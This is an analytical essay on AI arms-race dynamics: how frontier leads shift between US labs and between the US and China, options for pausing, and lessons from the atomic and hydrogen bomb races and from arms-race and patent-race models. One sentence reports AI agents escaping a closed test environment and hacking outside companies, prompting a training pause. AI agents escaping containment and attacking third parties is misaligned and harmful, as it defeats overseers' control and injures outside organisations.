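# Arms-race dynamics in frontier AI development: when a lead lasts and when it changes hands

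## What a race, a lead and a pause are

An arms race is a competition in which each side builds up its capability because the other side is doing the same. The term originally described military competition, and politicians, executives and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). A few companies are competing to build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the governments of the United States and China treat the result as a matter of national power. The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time and the developers who build them.

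In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta added that no company could realistically slow down by itself. That position assumes that if the leader stops, someone else will take the lead and the race will continue. Whether this is true depends on who is behind, how far behind they are, and how much of their progress comes from the leader.

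### Two races at once

American AI companies are in a close race with one another. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier companies against dozens of Chinese ones. The three are usually Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also puts Elon Musk's xAI close to them. The report's ratings come from a public site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. In March 2026 Anthropic was first with 1,503 points and OpenAI was fourth with 1,481. Under the chess formula used for such ratings, a 22-point gap means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 53 times in 100.

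A lead that small changes hands easily. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standardized tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1 had the top score at the end of 2024, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 regained the lead for OpenAI sixteen days later. This is an oscillating lead, one that passes back and forth between rivals. Some of the handovers may be noise, because the error margins of neighboring scores overlap.

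The United States, by contrast, held a durable lead over China, one that stayed with the same side over many rounds of progress even though its size varied. American developers built every model that reached the top of the index from 2023 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

So a halt in development should affect the two races differently. If OpenAI stopped tomorrow, Google or Anthropic would lead within weeks, if one of them did not already. If every American frontier company stopped, the Chinese developers would need months to catch up. The American government could also bind all the American companies at once, whereas no authority could bind both the American and Chinese governments.

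American and Chinese aims may also differ. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the China technology specialist Kyle Chan described American labs as racing each other toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do basically any cognitive task a person can. He said Chinese policymakers care more about getting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices, though some Chinese founders do talk about AGI. If he is right, China might be slower to spend heavily on frontier AI if American labs stopped advancing it, but that is a guess about motives, which could change once China had a chance to take the lead.

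### Why a lead is a number of months

A lead is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level of capability. If a Chinese model released in July matches an American model released in February, the American lead is five months.

A lead can also be measured in points on a test, but the scales are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale of its index by setting one 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 and the later GPT-5 at 150, and it warns users that an absolute score means nothing alone. The time that a gap in points represents also depends on how fast the field is moving. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on the index, while models that do not reason step by step before answering have risen by 6. Seven points is six months of progress at the faster rate and fourteen months at the slower one. In early 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained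 parameters anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by 8 points on average, which Epoch AI put at four months. At 14 points a year, the same gap would be nearly seven months.

A developer also needs to know its lead in months before slowing down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI development in democracies can slow only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over Chinese projects. On that view, a lead is time that can be used for a pause.

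The usual measure of a lead is backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) separates it from a forward-looking gap, the time a follower will need to reach what the leader has today. Trend lines fitted in July 2026 gave a backward gap of six months between Chinese and American models. They gave a forward gap of eleven months, counted from the April announcement of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the date when a Chinese model should match it. The forward gap is the one that matters for a pause, but it is a forecast that assumes everyone carries on as before. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) object to that assumption. They ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down, since part of China's capability rests on its own chips, talent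 and data and part comes from American sources.

The size of a lead also depends on the test. On an index weighted toward coding and agent tasks, scaling01 found the Chinese model Kimi K3 only about a month and a half behind, compared with roughly five months on Epoch's index. Bauschard asks "Lead in what?", since a country can have the best model but weaker robots. The difference that matters in a conflict is one that changes what one side can do to the other, which a single number of months doesn't measure.

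Leads shrink through leakage, which is any flow of the leader's results to followers, whether by publication, copied outputs, moving staff or theft. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of Google, which in 2017 published the transformer, the design that modern language models use. OpenAI then used that design to overtake Google. Compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run AI, is harder to transfer because a follower has to buy or build it. Chan cited estimates that American spending on compute would reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027.

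### Building more, or inventing first

"Arms race" can refer to two kinds of contest. In one, both sides already know how to make the weapon and compete over how many they have. In the other, nobody has the weapon yet, and each side wants to get it first.

The effect of a pause depends on whether the sides are building a known weapon or trying to invent something new. If one side stops building a known weapon, its rival can go on at the same rate because it needs nothing from the side that stopped. But when the leading inventor stops, someone else has to discover the next step. A follower that has relied on the leader's discoveries slows down, while one with a strong research program of its own may be barely affected.

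Advocates of racing in AI usually mean a race to invent something that would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, a capability so superior that its owner could overpower any rival. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* separates two claims that often go together: that the United States would finish such a race ahead of China, and that it would be better off than if it had never started the race. A country can gain on its rival and still end up worse off than before if the race has made both of them less safe.

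The contest over the atomic bomb shifted from invention to production. The United States invented the bomb in the secret wartime Manhattan Project and tested it in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Both governments then knew how to build the weapon, and together they built tens of thousands of warheads. At times they also invented new weapons, such as the hydrogen bomb. This was a symmetric race, meaning that the two sides had similar abilities and neither could end the race by stopping alone. If the United States had closed its weapons plants in 1960, the Soviet Union could have kept its own running.

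The AI frontier in 2026 is concentrated, meaning that very few developers lead and everyone else is clearly behind. The leaders are companies, most of them American, and they sell access to the models they are racing to build. A customer can collect a model's answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. The nuclear arms race had no real equivalent. Several of the leaders have also asked for a slowdown, including Amodei in his September 2026 proposal. If all the leaders stopped together, no equally advanced developer would be left to continue, and the followers would lose one of their sources of progress. People inside the companies still worry about one similarity to the nuclear race. Axios reports that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, likened the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate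 catastrophic risks.

### Three ways to stop

A pause temporarily stops capability development. OpenAI paused its own model training in 2026 after its AI agents escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Pacing slows development so that safety work can keep up, for example when a company holds back a finished model until outside evaluators have examined it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) states that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable. That is in tension with his own company's position in June, when Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that the world should have the option of a temporary pause and said that Anthropic expected to join one if its rivals verifiably did the same.

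The quickest kind of pause is for one developer to stop its own work, which needs nobody else's consent. Anthropic concedes that one lab could do this immediately but doubts that it would achieve much, because "it would change who the front-runner is" without starting any wider deliberation. That seems right for a single company in a near-tie. It does not apply if all the leading American developers stop at once, because the next developer is months behind them.

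A government can also try to stop a rival's work. A mild way to do this is through export controls. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and Chan told Brookings that this limits the compute of Chinese labs and slows them down, but also gives Beijing a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Sabotage and war are more severe options, and either side can attempt them. According to Bauschard, the research group FP Analytics warned in 2025 that if China believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable.

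The remaining way to pause is by agreement. Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone stop. Urging companies to stop does not change this. In 2023 a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but according to Lawfare no lab paused, since none could be confident that the others would follow.

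Anthropic says a pause would work only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped on the same terms and each could check on the others. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides. Checking is the hardest condition to meet because developers can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo. A lab that secretly continued could take the lead.

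### Whether "race" is the right word

Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, think it is wrong to describe AI development as a race, because it has no finish line. The space race had the Moon landing, whereas military AI capabilities accumulate with no fixed end. They argue that the only way to win for good would be to disable the competitor permanently, by conquest, by destroying its ability to do AI research or by threatening annihilation, though few people who talk about winning say they mean this.

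They also argue that a leader's fast progress speeds up its rivals. Their main example is o1, OpenAI's first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed that the approach worked, and competitors turned their effort toward it. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind.

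Their last complaint is that calling the competition a race helps to make it one. Each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response, a spiral that international relations scholars call the security dilemma. Some people also profit from the word. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings. R. David Edelman, a former White House adviser, told Brookings that in the United States "race" serves more to justify policy than to motivate it.

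Much of the comparison still holds. A competition without a finish line still has a leader, and the fear of being overtaken shapes what the leader does. AI may also have a threshold worth reaching first. Arbel and Tokson grant that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could bring enormous strategic advantages, but they object that racing to it before anyone can control it would be reckless. Leakage has also kept followers close without putting them ahead. On Epoch's index, R1 scored slightly above o1-mini, the small version from September, and below the full o1, which OpenAI had released in December.

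They also admit exceptions to their rule that knowledge spreads. Leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the finest chips, which AI needs, because those leads depend on factories, capital and know-how that nobody can download. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces the next AI systems, could be another exception. Arbel and Tokson doubted in May 2026 that it would compound fast enough to make a lead durable. By September, Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement.

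They conclude that an American lead is "worth having" but does not justify giving up ordinary regulation. The argument about leakage also counts against the companies' claim that stopping is futile, because if a leader's progress speeds up everyone behind it, a leader that stops also slows them down.

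## The atomic bomb: a monopoly that lasted four years

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from July 1945 to August 1949, and it lost that monopoly about when its scientists had predicted. American leaders had two good opportunities to hold back, but went ahead both times. The first came late in 1944, when Germany turned out not to be building a bomb, and the second came in the winter of 1949–50, when President Harry Truman had to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. How the Soviet Union reacted, and how it would have acted if the United States had held back, is directly relevant to the claim that a leader gains nothing by stopping.

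### A race that outlived its rival

German chemists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in 1938, and the Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb. In *The Franck Report* (Franck et al., 1945), project scientists in Chicago recalled that this fear had been their main motive for urging the government to build the weapon.

The fear turned out to be exaggerated. American scientists achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction at the University of Chicago in December 1942 (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). German scientists were still just short of one when the war in Europe ended 29 months later, according to Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, an intelligence history that the CIA later declassified.

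Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, where the Americans designed the bomb, thought this removed the reason for the work. *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from his memoir, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

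His colleagues stayed, and the reason they gave him most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would come out right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Most, he thought, had no scruples and left others to decide how to use their work.

No other country was close. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet bomb, estimated that the German project had about 1,000 people in total and that the Soviet project had a similar number or fewer in early 1945. If the Americans had stopped then, no country would have been working on a bomb at full speed, though Soviet physicists would presumably have continued their laboratory work.

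### The Franck Report and the Baruch Plan

Franck's committee told the Secretary of War in June 1945 that the monopoly would be short. It said Soviet physicists had understood the implications of fission in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years, even if the United States kept everything secret. Trying to corner the world's uranium would not work either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was almost certain to have some. The committee thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw even. It thought having more bombs would provide little safety, since an enemy who feared being outnumbered would be tempted to strike first.

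The committee also wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to observers from many countries, on a desert or a barren island, and then offer to renounce it. If an agreement looked hopeless, it saw a case for revealing nothing, so that rivals would join the race reluctantly and "on the basis of guesswork". Instead, the United States dropped two bombs on Japanese cities that August.

The next attempt to head off a race came in March 1946, when a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, with consultants led by David Lilienthal, proposed a treaty that would put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, starts from the premise that the monopoly could not last, and the committee expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. Other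 governments would need some technical information to judge the proposal, and the committee estimated that disclosing it might shorten a capable rival's five-year program by as much as a year.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, the authority would own or manage uranium mines and nuclear plants worldwide and inspect every country. No great power could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

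The Soviet government objected that it would have to halt its own program and open its territory while the Americans kept their bombs. It also distrusted an authority in which Western countries would have a majority. It proposed instead to ban the bomb first, destroy all existing bombs within three months, and then set up controls, with no change to the veto. The Americans objected that they would be giving up their bombs in return for a promise that nobody could check, and that the veto would protect a country that cheated. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

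Better terms might not have stopped Stalin from seeking a bomb. The Carnegie Corporation's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, quotes his judgment that Stalin would have wanted one whatever the Americans told him, because he feared the American monopoly. But neither government did much to test this. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that between Hiroshima and June 1946 the two governments arranged the UN commission and otherwise did not discuss the bomb.

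### How the Soviet Union caught up

Soviet physicists had made a strong start before the war reached them. Between 1939 and 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton worked out the conditions for an explosive chain reaction and calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, which can sustain such a reaction. They built on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published after wondering whether he should. Peierls and Otto Frisch used the same paper to persuade the British government that a bomb was practical.

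Moscow received intelligence about the atomic bomb early but at first did little with it. In the autumn of 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into spending heavily on work with no future. A year later Stalin approved a small project, led by the physicist Igor Kurchatov. As late as May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only about 400 more people for the main laboratory.

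Despite years of stolen reports, Stalin had funded little more than laboratory work on the bomb before Hiroshima. Proof that the weapon worked persuaded him to do more. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he set up a special committee and made the bomb the state's highest priority. He told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people involved, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction. OpenAI's release of o1 later had a somewhat similar effect, drawing its competitors toward reasoning models.

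Within a week of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. He left out the design of the bomb but described the main methods of producing fissile material and showed that several had worked. Soviet scientists soon had a Russian translation.

Spies supplied much of what Smyth had left out. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass spied at Los Alamos during the war, according to *Oscar Seborer*, a Los Alamos article about another suspected spy. Groves's security officers listened to telephone calls and read the mail, but Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that they caught no spies there.

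Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, was the most valuable of the spies. Some of his most important information concerned plutonium, an element that reactors make from uranium. Plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, so a bomb that brings two pieces together too slowly goes off early and weakly. The Los Alamos designers solved this with implosion, in which conventional explosives crush a ball of plutonium very fast. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to experiment with and did not know about the problem. Fuchs explained it and supplied a sketch of the bomb with its dimensions. Kurchatov and Khariton were under pressure to be quick, so they copied the American design.

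Secrecy inside the Soviet program wasted some of this advantage. Kurchatov could not tell most of his staff what he had read, so he suggested promising ideas in meetings and let them do the research. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (Goncharov, 1996) describes a later case from early 1949, when physicists working on a hydrogen bomb were relying on a guess of how readily two forms of hydrogen fuse that was tens of times too low. Beria's officials held stolen measurements but refused to show the documents to "extra" people. They sent only the numbers on April 27, twelve days after an American journal had printed similar data.

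The Soviet Union's worst shortage in August 1945 was of uranium. It had barely looked for the metal and did not know where its supply would come from. Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany found about 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov said saved a year on his first reactor. American troops had already removed 1,000 tons from territory due to come under Soviet occupation, and Groves had ordered the bombing of a German uranium plant. In December 1945 Groves claimed that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. The next year the Soviets found large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in their zone of Germany, and about 200,000 people eventually mined uranium for them in Eastern Europe.

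The dates suggest that the speed of the Soviet program depended more on mines and factories than on knowledge. Kurchatov's first reactor started up in December 1946, four years after the one in Chicago. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 32 months later, on August 29, 1949. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from their first reactor to their first test, with no design to copy. Soviet engineers worked in a devastated country, and by Holloway's account they had to shut down their first plutonium reactor for a year. They did not obtain highly enriched uranium, the other material for a bomb, until 1951.

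### What the spies were worth

Without espionage, the first Soviet bomb would have been possible in 1951 or 1952, by the estimates that Holloway considers best, so the spies saved the program two or three years. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. These figures are guesses about what would have happened without the spies, but they are fairly close to one another.

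Without the leak, the American monopoly would probably have lasted six or seven years instead of four. The Soviet Union had capable physicists and a government willing to spend whatever it took, so it would probably still have built the bomb. The United States also had many more bombs in 1949 and kept that advantage for decades. The evidence therefore does not support the common claim that the leak created a symmetric race. Still, two more years could have mattered politically, because they would have extended the monopoly past the outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950.

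American scientists predicted the date well. York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, recalls that at the end of the war most of those who had worked on the bomb expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. It astonished nearly everyone else. Many officers and politicians had thought the Soviets too backward to build a bomb for many years, according to a review of Holloway's book in the New York Review of Books. Weeks before the test, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, according to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a post on an aviation company's blog. Kurchatov had been too optimistic, and his first target was 1947, two years before the test.

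### The hydrogen bomb decision

By the autumn of 1949 both sides could make fission bombs, but nobody yet knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. Its designers hoped to use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, so that its atoms would fuse. If that worked, they could make the explosion larger by adding more fuel. They expected a weapon up to 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs of 1945.

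After the Soviet test, several scientists and officials pressed for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. According to an essay in the New York Review of Books, Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to his fellow commissioners on October 5, 1949, that it was time for a "quantum jump". The physicist Edward Teller had been arguing for the weapon for years. Its supporters held that a Soviet hydrogen bomb was only a matter of time, and that if the United States declined to build one, it would at best be choosing to become a second-class power.

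The commission consulted its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war. On October 30 these advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), unanimously opposed an all-out program, though they gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of success within five years. Six members wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the bomb, which they called a potential "weapon of genocide". They did not assume that the Soviet Union would also refrain. They wrote that an American program would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets used such a bomb, the large American stock of fission bombs would be enough for retaliation.

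In a separate opinion, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called for inviting other countries to join a pledge. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors. The committee believed nobody could be confident of a design without testing it, and Fermi and Rabi expected American instruments to detect preparations advanced enough to lead to a test.

The advisers wanted to hold back on one invention, but none of them proposed stopping the arms race as a whole. The same report recommended studying how to expand production of fissile material, doing more work on battlefield atomic weapons, and researching the use of a little fusion fuel to boost fission bombs.

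Truman overruled it and announced on January 31, 1950, that work on the hydrogen bomb would go forward, after a debate held almost entirely in secret. On November 1, 1952, the United States exploded Mike, the first true hydrogen bomb, with the force of 10 million tons of TNT, or 10 megatons. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a device with some fusion fuel that yielded about 0.4 megatons. The American Bravo test reached 15 megatons in March 1954. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb of the same general type as Mike in November 1955, at 1.6 megatons.

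The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) puts the Soviet Union three years behind the United States on the hydrogen bomb when corresponding designs are compared. It rejects the estimate of ten months because that counts the August 1953 device, which was really a large boosted fission bomb.

### York's case for waiting

Herbert York, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1950s, asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had ignored the example. He discussed this in his 1975 article and at greater length in his book *The Advisors*.

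In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet program runs as it actually did, and its partly thermonuclear test of August 1953 alarms Washington into starting a crash program. If that program had taken as long as the real one, it would have produced a Mike-sized explosion in April 1956. York thought it would probably have gone faster, because computers had improved greatly since 1950 and the boosting experiments would have supplied real data. He put the explosion between September 1955 and April 1956. The first fully thermonuclear Soviet test came in November 1955, so the United States would have been at most about five months behind.

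He did not think five months would have mattered, since going from a first test to a large stock of weapons usually took several years and the United States had more production capacity. In the meantime, the country could also have relied on the half-megaton fission bomb it tested in November 1952.

York thought it more likely that the Soviet hydrogen bomb would have come only in 1957 or 1958, after an American one. He reasoned that without Mike, Soviet scientists would not have learned that a much better design existed, or had the test's radioactive fallout, which might have contained clues to that design. He also saw a chance, much less than even, that the delay would have lasted until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power and that they would have agreed to ban the weapon.

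Evidence from the Soviet side has since weakened parts of this argument. Fuchs gave a Soviet agent detailed papers on the American hydrogen bomb studies in March 1948, and Stalin had a translation in April. On June 10, nineteen months before Truman's announcement, Stalin's government ordered work on a Soviet version. Andrei Sakharov, who became its main designer, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and pressed on either way. This evidence makes a joint renunciation seem less achievable, but it weakens York's main calculation less, because York already assumed that the Soviets would press on.

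The evidence on Mike is a more direct problem. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists supported York's suspicion about the fallout, noting that British scientists had learned the key to the design from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. But Holloway cites a 1953 Soviet memorandum whose writers were unsure whether Mike had been a thermonuclear test and did not know its yield. He believes that Bravo spurred the Soviet designers in 1954, and that they found the design themselves rather than from debris. They may not have needed Bravo, since Goncharov found the basic idea of a two-stage bomb in a report that Sakharov wrote in January 1949 and then did not return to for five years.

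Other evidence favors York. Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, and Beria did nothing. Within weeks of Truman's announcement he had demanded draft decrees, and Stalin signed them at once. In the covering letter Beria wrote that the bomb would be difficult and expensive, but the Soviet Union needed it because the enemy would have it. Beria had been busy with the fission bomb until August 1949 and might have turned to the hydrogen bomb anyway, but the American decision seems to have hurried him.

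York was probably right that waiting would have harmed the United States little. It had a large stock of fission bombs and could safely have come second by a few months. The benefit of waiting is much less certain. It might have delayed the Soviet weapon by two or three years, or not at all.

### From monopoly to parity

The number of warheads on each side changed much more slowly than the technology did. In the table, the American figure for 1948 comes from the Carnegie Corporation and the other totals come from Holloway, who warns that there are no good Soviet figures after about 1954. The Soviet numbers for 1953 to 1960 are calculated from his estimate that the Soviet arsenal was about a tenth the size of the American one. The American number for the mid-1980s is his world total of 70,000 minus the warheads held by the Soviet Union and the smaller nuclear powers.

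| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 56 | 0 |
| 1953 | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| 1957 | about 5,000 | about 500 |
| 1960 | over 20,000 | about 2,000 |
| Mid-1980s | under 30,000 | about 40,000 |

Eleven years after the first Soviet test, the United States still had roughly ten times as many warheads. Holloway traces the later Soviet buildup to a decision by Soviet leaders, after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, to match the American numbers. They did this mainly because they thought the Americans would not otherwise treat them as equals, and less because they had targets for so many warheads. The Soviet total passed the American one in the late 1970s, about thirty years after the atomic espionage.

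### Why the monopoly did not stop the Soviet program

The United States had only nine atomic bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, too few to seriously threaten a country as large as the Soviet Union. Stalin knew this from Fuchs. He did not expect a war soon, since the United States was sending its soldiers home, and he decided to look unafraid so that the Americans would gain nothing from the bomb. He told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. American officials discussed using the bomb as a "master card" in negotiations over Eastern Europe but never worked out how.

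Some people wanted to go further. In January 1946 Groves wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy the plants of any country that tried. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned with Rotblat against nuclear weapons, argued several times between 1945 and 1948 that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control. In the summer of 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly called for considering a war to compel peace. Soon afterward the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, for talking to a reporter about bombing Soviet atomic plants.

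Truman rejected the idea publicly that September. His advisers had already done so in April, in the strategy paper NSC-68. They thought most Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and they doubted it would work. Even after heavy bombing, the Soviet army could probably have overrun most of Europe and Asia.

Anyone planning to stop the Soviet program by force also had to know how far along it was, and a government threatening a rival's AI program would face the same difficulty. An official who believed the CIA's estimate in the summer of 1949 would have thought there were four years left to decide, when there were only weeks. The United States did not have an arsenal that could have made such a threat overwhelming until years later. Holloway describes a study from the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov which concluded that the roughly 1,000 American fission bombs of 1953 would not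 have won the United States a war. By 1957 the United States had some 5,000 weapons, including hydrogen bombs, and could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert, but by then the Soviet Union had hundreds of warheads of its own.

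## How a gap grows, shrinks or changes hands

After 1949 the American and Soviet arsenals grew partly in response to each other. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who also worked on the mathematics of weather, had written equations for this kind of race thirty years earlier. He was a Quaker and began the work while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, writes the equations for two countries, A and B, whose levels of arms are x and y:

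dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two arsenals grow over time t. In A's equation, ky is A's reaction to B's arms, so a larger k means A's government reacts more strongly. The term −ax, which Richardson called fatigue, means that the more arms A already has, the more their cost slows its buildup. The constant g is grievance, A's reasons for arming that do not depend on how many arms B has. In B's equation, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g.

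If B adds one unit of arms and keeps it, A adds k/a units before fatigue balances the extra threat. B responds to each of those with l/b units, so its original unit leads it to add another kl/ab. When ab is greater than kl, each round of reaction is smaller than the last and the race is stable, with both arsenals settling at fixed levels. When ab is less than kl, each round is larger and the arsenals grow without limit. With a = b = 0.2, k = l = 0.1 and g = h = 10, both arsenals settle at 100. If k and l are 0.3 instead, both arsenals eventually grow by about 10 percent per unit of time.

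Neither country can keep taking the lead back from the other in this model. Except in the borderline case where ab equals kl, the solution for each arsenal is a constant plus two terms that grow or shrink like e^(λt), where λ is a root of

λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0

which gives

λ = [−(a + b) ± √((a − b)² + 4kl)] / 2.

The model could oscillate only if the number under the square root were negative, and with k and l positive it is always positive. Both roots are below zero exactly when ab is greater than kl, which confirms the condition for stability. The difference x − y is a constant plus two exponentials, so it can cross zero at most twice. One country may overtake the other and then lose the lead again, but the lead cannot change hands after that.

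Changes to the arms-race model can produce oscillations, for example if k and l have opposite signs, so that one country disarms while its rival arms. That would be unusual in a race. Varma, in *Effect of Grievance on the Dynamics of Arms Race*, obtained oscillations by letting each nation react to all of its rival's past conduct. But these are oscillations in the size of arsenals, whereas the lead in AI changes hands when a rival releases a better model.

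In Richardson's equations, if B alone freezes its arsenal at y, A's arsenal settles at (ky + g)/a, even in a race that was running away. In the runaway example above, a freeze at 100 leaves A with 200, so B's restraint limits A's arms but leaves B well behind. A country that arms mainly for reasons of its own, with a small k and a large g, would hardly react to the freeze.

Richardson said his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think", and the evidence for the model is weak. He fitted it to the military spending of the two European alliances, which grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914. Smith points out that pressures inside each country can produce the same growth without any reaction to the rival. Most surveys of later work have found little sign of stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern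 seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

### When a small lead makes the follower give up

In Richardson's model both countries already know how to make the weapon. Economists have studied races to invent something, usually patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery gets most of the reward. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) analyzes when two firms keep competing and when the one behind quits.

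In the simplest case, a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with the time it has spent on research. Both firms work at the same pace, so the one that started first always has the better chance. The prize is big enough to pay for one research program but not two. Under these assumptions, the late starter drops out immediately, even if it is only a day behind.

If both firms keep going, the leader is the first to reach the point where it expects to make money despite having a rival. From then on it will not quit, so the follower, which still expects a loss, has to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower quits at the start to save its money. It might have had almost an even chance of making the discovery, but that was not enough to cover the cost.

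A follower stays in the race if it has some hope of leapfrogging, the term Fudenberg and colleagues use for a follower becoming the favorite. This can happen when research comes in stages. If the firms need a preliminary invention before they can work on the final product, the less experienced firm may get lucky and make that invention first, and the former leader may then quit.

Secrecy can also make leapfrogging possible. Fudenberg and colleagues modeled this as two firms moving toward a finish line. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost, and it learns its rival's move only afterward. If the firms are level and close enough to the finish, both take two steps. A firm two or more steps behind quits. A firm one step behind chooses at random between quitting and taking two steps, and the leader chooses at random between one step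 and two. The leader varies its choice because always taking one step would let its rival catch up, while always taking two would waste money on a rival that had already quit.

The odds still favor the leader heavily. Suppose the prize is worth 20, a single step costs 1 and a double step costs 3, with the leader two steps from the finish and the follower three. In the model, the follower takes a double step one time in 12, and the leader takes a single step three times in seven. The follower draws level only when both happen, one time in 28. If the firms can see each other's work sooner, the follower gives up at an even smaller gap.

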